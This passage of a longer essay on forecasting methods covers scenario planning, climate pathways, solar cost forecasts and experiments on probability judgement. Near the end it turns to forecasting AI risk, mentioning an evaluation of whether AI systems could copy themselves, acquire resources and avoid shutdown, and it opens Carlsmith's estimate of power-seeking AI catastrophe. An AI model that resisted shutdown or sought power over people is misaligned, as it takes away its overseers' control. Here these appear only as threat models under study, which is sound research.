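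Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, give the closest thing to an insiders' assessment of Shell's scenarios. One had worked on Shell's scenario team and the other had been a senior executive there, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work. They found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They believe that scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, and that the global ones helped only indirectly, by making it easier for managers to question one another's assumptions. They also cite a survey of 77 large companies in which organised foresight appeared to add value, but a survey of this kind doesn't show how the same companies would have done without organised foresight.

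The method's reputation is also poor evidence. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenarios gained their authority through the business of "thought leadership", which relied on the charisma of people like Wack. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, notes that little empirical research followed Wack's much-cited articles. Experimenters can directly test the narrower question of whether scenario exercises correct people's biases, and Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, call the evidence on this mixed.

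There is better evidence that the scenarios had influence. Turnbull found from Wack's papers and British government archives that they affected both Shell and Edward Heath's government. Shell's planners urged governments to save energy, partly to show oil producers that their customers had other options. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), sees the scenarios as tools for persuading managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. If she is right, it would be odd to judge them mainly by how well they predicted the future, and a government shown a company's scenarios should ask which futures the company left out.

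### Climate stories without probabilities

Wack and Newland avoided probabilities and asked only that a scenario be plausible. Their approach spread widely. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed had drawn on Shell's process, and governments and research institutes now write similar sets of scenarios for AI. Climate researchers also left out probabilities, which started an argument in their field that is still not fully settled.

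In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. A team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic wrote four storylines about how societies might develop up to 2100. Modelling groups turned these into 40 scenarios with figures for population, income, energy use and emissions. None of the scenarios included new policies to limit climate change. Their yearly carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from roughly 4 billion to 30 billion tonnes of carbon. Scenarios within one storyline shared the same population path and had similar economic growth, but their emissions covered most of that range, depending on whether people kept burning fossil fuels or moved to other energy sources.

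The team did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or name one as the most likely. In 2001, the IPCC combined the scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, again without saying which part of the range was more likely.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that nobody could plan with such a range. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know whether the chance of 5.8°C is one in five or one in a thousand. He argued that if experts did not give probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own, and many would assume every value in the range was equally likely.

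An invented example shows why that assumption goes wrong. Suppose that people emit 1, 2 or 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by 1, 1.5 or 2°C. Multiplying each emissions total by each warming figure gives nine outcomes between 1 and 6°C, most of them towards the lower end. If the three emissions totals are equally likely, and so are the three warming figures, the chance of more than 3.5°C is three in nine, or 33%. Somebody who knew only the range and spread the probability evenly across it would say 50%.

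Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with expert opinion that looked more reliable than it was.

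The argument about frequencies is the weaker part of this reply. Kaplan and Garrick had already defined probability as a degree of belief, and planners use such probabilities for one-off events all the time. The argument about choice is harder to answer. The chance of passing 3°C is a sum over the possible emissions paths:

P(above 3°C) = Σ P(path) × P(above 3°C given that path)

Scientists can estimate the second factor from physics, but the first depends partly on what governments do after reading the scientists' report. A government deciding on its own emissions policy can mostly rely on the second factor, because it wants to know what would follow from each path. The city with the sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so it needs both factors, and each side in the debate was therefore right about one of these two readers.

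Schneider's prediction that others would fill the gap came true within months. In *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming* (2001), Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that warming from 1990 to 2100 would fall between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Planners could use this estimate, but equal weighting made it depend on how many scenarios the modellers had written for each storyline, and they had not chosen those numbers to represent probabilities.

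### Radiative forcing as a label

The scenarios of 2000 were also slow to use. Economists wrote the emissions paths, climate modellers then ran them through their models, and researchers who studied harvests or floods waited for the results. By the time those researchers published, the economic assumptions were years old.

Moss, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, described a way to do the work in parallel. They organised it around *radiative forcing*, the change that people have caused in the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide alone, a standard approximation is

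forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / 278)

where C is the concentration in parts per million and 278 is the level before industrialisation. Doubling the concentration gives 3.7 watts per square metre. Reaching 4.5 takes about 645 parts per million, and reaching 8.5 takes about 1,360, nearly five times the original level.

The researchers chose four pathways from the published literature and named them 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5, after their approximate forcing in 2100. Each came with a full set of greenhouse gas concentrations, which is most of the input for a climate model, so climate modellers could start at once without knowing future incomes or birth rates. Meanwhile, economists wrote new scenarios of how society might develop and calculated what would have to happen in each for forcing to end at one of the same four levels. Researchers studying harvests and floods could then combine a climate projection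 with a social scenario.

Forcing suited this purpose because population, technology and policy affect the global climate largely through it, so climate modellers can ignore nearly everything that led to it. A given level of forcing does not determine the exact temperature, though. For its version of the 8.5 pathway, the IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 4.4°C of warming by the last two decades of the century, compared with the late nineteenth century, and a range from 3.3 to 5.7°C.

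Very different societies can produce the same forcing. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), who built the original 8.5 pathway, assumed 12 billion people in 2100, slow income growth and little improvement in energy efficiency. O'Neill, Tebaldi and colleagues (2016), who designed the next round of climate experiments, paired 8.5 with fast economic growth, heavy fossil fuel use and a population that peaks and then falls to about 7 billion. The climates are similar, but a heatwave would kill far fewer people in the second society, where most families could afford air conditioning, so an estimate of deaths under 8.5 needs to specify the society as well as the forcing.

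### The 8.5 pathway and business as usual

Of the four original pathways, 8.5 was the only one that left out climate policy altogether. That made it easy to read as the future the world would get if governments did nothing, and many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual". Climate modellers liked it because strong forcing makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather.

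Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, argued that the 8.5 pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Reaching it would generally require burning five times as much coal by 2100, which is more than anyone could profitably mine, by some estimates. They judged that policies already in place would lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with nearly 5°C in the 8.5 pathway. A study that used 8.5 as its baseline would therefore overstate what further climate policy could achieve, and could make limiting warming look hopeless.

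Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in the 8.5 pathway. They also calculated that the pathway was the best match up to 2050 under current and announced policies. They argued that 8.5 was still the most useful choice for banks and insurers, which mostly plan over the next few decades.

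Hausfather and Peters answered that the match came from two errors that cancelled out. Actual fossil fuel emissions had been lower than in the pathway, and emissions from clearing land had been higher. Fossil fuel emissions matter more for the forecast, because a fivefold increase in coal use drives the pathway to 8.5 later in the century. A good match over fifteen years is also weak evidence about 2100, since the four pathways were still fairly close together in those years. Schwalm and colleagues have a stronger case for using 8.5 as a stress test up to mid-century than as a forecast.

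In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent developments in the energy sector. It did not rule out concentrations that high, because warming could cause soils and forests to release more carbon than expected. A forcing label doesn't distinguish between human emissions and this extra carbon, so evidence that people are unlikely to burn that much coal doesn't make forcing of 8.5 impossible.

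The latest set of scenarios responds to both points. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2025), van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues judged emissions as high as those in the 8.5 pathway implausible and dropped them, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. They named the new scenarios after the course of emissions, such as "high", "medium" and "low", instead of a forcing level. They also prioritised runs in which the model calculates from emissions how much carbon stays in the air, so that the results include uncertainty about soils and forests. The set still has no numerical probabilities, but discarding a pathway as implausible is a judgement about its probability, which is a good part of what Schneider had asked for.

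### Solar power

Falling solar costs were one reason the 8.5 pathway came to look so unlikely. Few scenario writers had foreseen how fast those costs would fall.

Some scenarios were broadly right about solar power. Jefferson reports that in January 1977 Shell's planners picked solar panels as the only alternative to oil whose costs were likely to fall steeply. They made a good guess that solar would have no major effect before the first few decades of the twenty-first century, but they were far too optimistic in suggesting that its cost might fall by 90% between 1985 and 2000. In one of Shell's two 1992 scenarios, solar panels and other renewables could produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels in many places by 2020. That is close to what happened, but the other scenario described a divided world with constricted energy markets, and the planners didn't say which was more likely.

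The large energy models' numerical projections were much less accurate. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. All came from the kind of model that researchers use for climate scenarios. On average, they projected that the cost would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. It actually fell by about 15% a year.

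Projections of deployment were also too low. The central scenario in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* for 2012 had the world's solar capacity reaching about 600 gigawatts in 2035, a level the world passed around 2020. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues, 2017) found that models had consistently underestimated solar deployment, partly because of how they treated falling costs and government support. Way and colleagues point out that modellers had built in limits, such as a minimum cost and a maximum growth rate, and that solar power repeatedly broke both. The errors in cost and deployment also reinforced each other, because a model that assumes expensive panels projects few installations, and with few installations it projects little fall in price.

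The simplest alternative is to extend the trend in cost. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the cost of a technology as falling by a steady percentage each year, with random shocks. They tested the model on the records of 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what followed. A forecast for solar panels, whose price had been falling by roughly 10% a year, could then include a range based on past errors.

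Way and colleagues also used *Wright's law*, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar panels, the long-run fall is about 20% per doubling. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 710 in 2020, a little over four doublings, so Wright's law gives a 2020 cost of 0.8 to the power of 4.15, or about 40%, of the 2010 cost. The table compares these methods using simple arithmetic.

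| Basis of the projection | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 model projections (2.6% a year) | 77 |
| Upper limit of those projections (6% a year) | 54 |
| Wright's law at 20% per doubling, with actual deployment | 40 |
| Long-run trend in panel prices (10% a year) | 35 |
| Outcome (15% a year) | 20 |

Both trends came much closer than the models, but they were still too pessimistic. The line for Wright's law also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess how many panels people would install. If capacity had only tripled, the law would have given a cost of 70, little better than the average model. The yearly trend requires no guess about deployment, but it assumes that whatever had been pushing costs down would continue.

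Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. For six energy technologies, they checked both specialists' earlier estimates and forecasts based on cost trends against costs in 2019. The trend-based forecasts were generally more accurate, but nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress.

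Several features of solar power made this possible. Its cost per watt is easy to define, and people had recorded it in much the same way for decades. Manufacturers make huge numbers of panels, which gives them many chances to improve the process, whereas nuclear plants are large projects, often adapted to a single site. Way and colleagues found no comparable long-run decline in the prices of coal, oil and gas, where better technology lowers costs but the need to dig deeper raises them. Forecasters could also test the method on dozens of other technologies before relying on it.

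Solar costs also kept falling partly because governments sustained demand, paying for panels while they were still expensive. From 2000 Germany paid generous fixed prices for solar electricity, other countries followed, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply them. A scenario writer in 2000 could reasonably have described a world in which governments lost interest, and costs would probably have fallen more slowly in that world.

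Oil demand had looked just as steady before 1973. Wack reprinted a well-respected oil company's 1978 forecast, which gave a range for world demand up to 1990. By 1984 demand was far below that range, because high prices had led people to use less oil.

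## Experiments on how trees, stories and conditional questions change estimates

Most numbers in a fault tree or scenario are judgements, including many that look like measurements. Since the 1970s, psychologists have laid out the same facts in different ways and compared the probabilities people gave. In several of these experiments, the layout alone changed an estimate by a factor of two or three.

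### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine trouble and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by starting trouble and divided them among the branches. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every student was warned that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

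Cutting a branch off a diagram doesn't change why cars break down, so students with a pruned tree should have raised the share for "all other problems" by the combined share of the missing branches. They raised it by only a small part of that amount.

| Who estimated, and which branches were missing | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have been after pruning | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
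| Students (starting, ignition, mischief) | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students (battery, fuel, engine) | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics (starting, ignition, mischief) | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The rest went to the causes still in the diagram. In the first row, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, called them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In their figures, the mechanics did a little better than that description suggests, moving about 41% of the probability that needed moving, compared with 16% for students with the same pruned tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found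 that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. That is the worse problem for a planner, because a forgotten cause lowers the estimate of the whole risk as well as distorting the estimates of its parts. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the tree divided it into two branches. If a network specialist draws a water utility's tree with eight boxes for hacking and one for bribed staff, the estimates will probably lean towards hacking before anyone has looked at evidence.

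*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three of the possible reasons why people underestimate the "other" branch: the missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Planners would want to know which reason applies, because the remedies differ. If causes don't come to mind, a second team could list them before seeing the tree. If people trust the tree too much, its author could list what it omits.

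### Naming the possibilities

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, which they called its support, s. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

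P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an engineer asks whether an outside attack or faulty equipment stopped a pump. In her mind, "outside attack" has a support of 2 and "faulty equipment" has 6, so she puts the chance of an attack at 2/8, or 25%. A colleague then spells out "a stolen password, a malicious email or some other outside attack". This tells her nothing new about the pump, but it raises the support for an attack to 4 and her estimate to 4/10, or 40%. If the colleague also lists kinds of equipment fault, again adding no new information, and raises that side's support to 10, her estimate falls to 4/14, or about 29%.

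Psychologists call this listing *unpacking*. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested it by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with appendicitis and two other diagnoses added. In the short list, "none of the above" covered every illness except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, and doctors gave it 50%. The same illnesses received a total of 69% in the long list, where three of them were named. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

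Appendicitis is a common cause of such pain, and some doctors may not have thought of it. Forgetting can't explain the results of the next experiment, in which 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man who had suffered a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. On average they gave 14% to his dying in hospital, 26% to his leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% to his living between one and ten years, and 69% to his living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the four averages add up to 164%.

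The Tel Aviv physicians had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were given was likely, because they knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. Tversky and Koehler ruled out such a hint more clearly by having people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The percentages still added up to more than 100.

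The problem largely disappeared when there were only two possibilities. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same heart patient, half of them put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the other half put his chance of dying at 21%. Support theory predicts that such pairs add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% and revised the theory to allow for them. Unpacking an event usually raises its estimate, but other psychologists have lowered an estimate by unpacking the event into untypical examples, such as illnesses that few people die of.

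It can also change what people do. In another test, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Of those told that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose version also named several dangerous conditions.

Planners can miss a risk when a tree is too short, but a longer list isn't always more accurate, because it can inflate the risk. In the Tel Aviv experiment, every group overestimated its outcome compared with published survival figures. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, so that planners don't weigh one carefully described threat against a vague "everything else". Asking how many cases out of 100 would have a given outcome may also help, since Tversky and Koehler found smaller excesses when people judged frequencies.

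### When splitting an estimate improves it

Unlike the experiments above, *Judgmental Decomposition* (Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong, 1994) tested whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate, using quantities with known values. MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Decomposition improved accuracy on the nine problems where the quantity was extreme (usually a very large number) and people were very unsure of it, but not on the other six. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made estimates of other quantities worse.

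Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a quantity is the product of four factors, and people are typically wrong about each by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical error in the product is

3^√4 = 9

Splitting an estimate into four factors helps a lot when a direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 100, but it makes the estimate worse when the direct guess would be wrong by only a factor of 2. If all four factors are wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, their product is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which is only slightly better than being wrong by a factor of 100.

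The chance of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, and many people think it is extreme, so it seems to be the kind of quantity that MacGregor and Armstrong would split into parts. But their participants worked with correct formulas and were unsure only of the inputs. Someone estimating a new AI risk also has to invent the formula, and may leave out a route to catastrophe or treat related steps as independent.

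### Detailed stories

Some of the best-known evidence on stories comes from *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The paper described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% said that she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Their answer, an example of the conjunction fallacy, cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

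Professional forecasters did much the same with world politics. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 participants at a forecasting conference into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in the same year. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, over three times as high, for the two events together.

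Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself. The two estimates can't both be right, but it isn't obvious which was the mistake. The usual interpretation is that the story of an invasion was too persuasive. But 0.14% may have been too low because the forecasters who saw the shorter version didn't think of Poland, much as the Stanford doctors may not have thought of appendicitis.

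A planner can learn more by asking for the two probabilities separately. If the chance of an invasion is 1%, and the chance of a suspension given an invasion is 40%, then the total chance of a suspension must be at least 0.4%. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say which of the two figures is too high.

Gigerenzer (1991), a psychologist and long-standing critic of this research, argued that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. If probability means only long-run frequency, it does not apply to a single case such as whether Linda is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman's own results give him some support. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100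 instead, only 25% made this error.

This is a good reason to ask about frequencies where possible. A planner can picture 100 water utilities and ask how many would lose their pumps. Planners can't do this for a one-off event such as a cold war, but they still give such events probabilities. Even then, a combination of events can't be more probable than any one of them.

Vividness also affects how the public responds to a story. Slovic and colleagues recall that scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s raised the remote possibility that newly made organisms would escape. The public at first praised them for their openness. As the debate went on, the most frightening versions got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The psychologists argued that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence.

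But people also overlook risks when they have no story to consider. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that managers on flood plains treated the last big flood as the largest they needed to worry about. They had trouble imagining a flood that had never happened, and a scenario should help with that.

### What scenario exercises do to experts' estimates

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had specialists and non-specialists work through stories of how Canada and Japan might develop, including futures that most of them had thought unlikely. The stories made those futures seem more probable, but the participants did not lower their estimates for the alternatives by as much, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one.

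Tetlock had earlier divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who borrow from many. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they also overreacted more to the scenarios, presumably because they were more willing to entertain each new story.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one doesn't remove the distortion that stories cause. Suppose an expert gives four futures probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. After an afternoon of stories about the three less likely ones, she raises them to 40%, 30% and 20% but leaves the first at 60%, for a total of 150%. Dividing everything by 1.5 brings the total back to 100% and gives 40%, 27%, 20% and 13%, but the least likely future has still risen from 5% to 13%.

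People are usually too sure of themselves, and Paul Schoemaker argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that planners could use people's susceptibility to persuasive stories to correct this overconfidence. In his experiments, business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios.

Wider ranges are probably an improvement. Slovic and colleagues report that when researchers ask people for a range that has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. They add that Rasmussen's team set its reactor ranges with a procedure known to make ranges too narrow.

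Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results are compatible, because in both cases stories made people take more outcomes seriously. This helps people whose ranges were too narrow but harms those whose probabilities already added up to one. A planner could therefore collect the probabilities of particular futures first, then use scenarios to explore how far a quantity might plausibly go.

*Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, reports other benefits from an experiment with management students. Those who used scenario planning were less affected by framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. They also scored better on decision quality, but neither result shows whether their predictions improved.

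Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found more mixed results in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, which reports field experiments with experts judging investments in transport infrastructure. Using scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in the scenario they had read and fell if it did badly. After several scenarios, they were more inclined to choose flexible options.

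Flexibility is often a sensible response to uncertainty, although it usually costs extra. The dependence on the particular scenario is more worrying, because it gives the scenario writers a lot of influence over which projects go ahead.

### Asking what an indicator would change

A story about how harm might come about raises conditional questions, such as how likely the harm would be if a certain event happened. People's answers also depend on the wording. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups answered differently worded questions about the same conditional probabilities, the death rates of people with various illnesses. The group that estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients would die typically said 393. The group that was told how many people had caught influenza and estimated the number of deaths gave figures equivalent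 to 6 per 100,000. The equivalent figure was 26 for the group that estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and 511 for the group that estimated the number of survivors from the number of deaths. The true rate was 1 per 100,000, and the highest answer was 85 times the lowest.

Conditional questions can still help a planner decide what to watch. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, published a method for this in 2024 as *Conditional Trees*. The interviewer starts with a distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and asks an expert which events in the next few years would most change their estimate of its probability. The expert then gives the probability of each event, and the probability of the final outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. Events that might follow from those form the next level of branches.

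Take a final risk that an expert puts at 10%. She names an indicator with a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, she will raise the risk to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. These figures are consistent, because the average of the two later estimates, weighted by their chances, equals today's:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

There is a 20% chance that her estimate will move by 20 points and an 80% chance that it will move by 5, so the expected shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. An indicator with even odds of moving her estimate to 11% or to 9% would shift it by 1 point either way. She would learn much less from that indicator, although its outcome is harder to guess.

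In general, if the indicator has a chance q of occurring, and the two later estimates are a and b, then

expected shift = 2 × q × (1 − q) × |a − b|

An indicator scores well if both results are reasonably likely and would lead to very different estimates. A very unlikely event can score badly even if it would change the estimate a lot. For example, if an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimated risk to 60%, the expected shift is only about 1 percentage point.

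| | 20% chance | Even odds | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final risk if the indicator occurs | 30% | 11% | 60% |
| Final risk if it does not | 5% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Expected shift | 8 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Expected fall in squared error | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

The last row uses a measure that forecasters often use to score probabilities, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. By this measure, the first indicator is 100 times as informative as the second instead of 8 times, and the rare event is 25 times as informative. How many times more informative one indicator is than another therefore depends heavily on the measure.

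The expert can also check her figures by calculating how likely the indicator would be with and without a catastrophe. If catastrophe is coming, her figures imply a chance of 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1, or 60%, that the indicator will appear first. If it isn't coming, the chance is 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 16%. If she doesn't believe that the indicator is nearly four times as likely when catastrophe is coming, her 30% is too high.

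It's easy to forget that the indicator will probably not occur. Its absence should lower the estimate to 5%, but nothing prompts anyone to make that revision. Even an informative indicator is of little use to a planner if the decision would be the same whether or not it occurred. If a safeguard is justified once the risk passes 20%, the indicator with the 20% chance could trigger it, and so could the rare event, but the one with even odds could not.

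For *Conditional Trees*, the institute's researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions), which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, from which the researchers calculated how informative each question was about extinction by 2100. The average tree question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. This is encouraging evidence that the interviews produce better questions. But the result depends on how much eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether those changes would make their forecasts more accurate.

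### Indicators and disagreement about AI risk

The institute also used conditional questions to find out why informed people disagree so much. For its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 22 participants spent weeks discussing the risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

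Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point. An indicator can tell each side a lot and still do little to settle their disagreement, because good or bad news may move both sides in the same direction.

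The two groups also had fairly similar expectations for the next few years. They differed mainly over what would happen later, and they could learn little about that from any answer available by 2030. A few early tests would therefore not have produced agreement in time for planners to act.

Changing the question had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The longer period and wider range of harms must account for much of the sceptics' jump from 0.12%, though support theory suggests that naming several bad outcomes may also have raised the estimate. Either way, two people who disagree widely about the risk of extinction by 2100 might still agree on much policy.

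In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and planned to continue for three years. The panel has more than 300 specialists from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and the institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Many of the questions are about intermediate outcomes that will be known within a few years, such as AI's share of electricity use, so the institute can score the panel's forecasts long before anyone knows how the larger risks turned out.

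One early question combined this approach with scenarios. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outperform any software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. Panel members estimated what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that each scenario was closest to what had happened. In the results published in late 2025, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves about half for moderate progress.

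The wording avoids two of the problems in the earlier experiments. The three shares must add up to 100%, so if a vivid account of one future raises its share, the others have to fall. And because the question is about the closest match, the estimate isn't the probability that every detail comes true. But a planner can learn little from the 23% for rapid progress about any single item in the description. The chance that AI outperforms every software engineer by 2030 could be higher or lower than 23%.

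### From short tasks to professional planning

Many of these results come from students who spent a few minutes on a problem they didn't care about, using a tree or a story that someone else had written. Professional planners work on one risk for months, argue with colleagues and sometimes face an outside review, so we shouldn't expect their errors to be the same size. With pruned trees, for example, the mechanics did somewhat better than the students.

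The direction of the errors carries over better. Mechanics, doctors, professional forecasters and Tetlock's political specialists all made mistakes in their own fields that resembled those of students. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the answer, and all seven missed. One surprise could have misled them all, since they were judging the same embankment, but seven misses would still be surprising if the ranges were well judged.

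Experience probably helps most where people learn whether they were right. A mechanic finds out within the hour whether the battery was the problem. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe may never find out, so years of practice at making such estimates are less reason to trust their judgment than the mechanic's 15 years of experience.

A planning team can also run the doctors' experiment on its own estimators, giving half of them a short tree and the other half a long one, with the same facts. If the short-tree group estimates a risk of 4% and the long-tree group 9%, layout alone has changed the estimate by about five points, and the team should be wary of any safeguard that looks worthwhile under only one of the two trees.

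## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of existential risk from AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities, much as Rasmussen's team had done for reactor accidents. He had no failure records to use, so all six probabilities are his own judgements. Multiplied together, they give about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

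Carlsmith uses *existential catastrophe* to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, even if it doesn't kill everyone. His estimate covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power for themselves, so it excludes those caused by people misusing obedient AI.

### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He needs all three properties because he worries that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner may have a reason to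 seek it even if nobody asked it to.

Each probability in the table's second column assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last two columns follow by multiplication.

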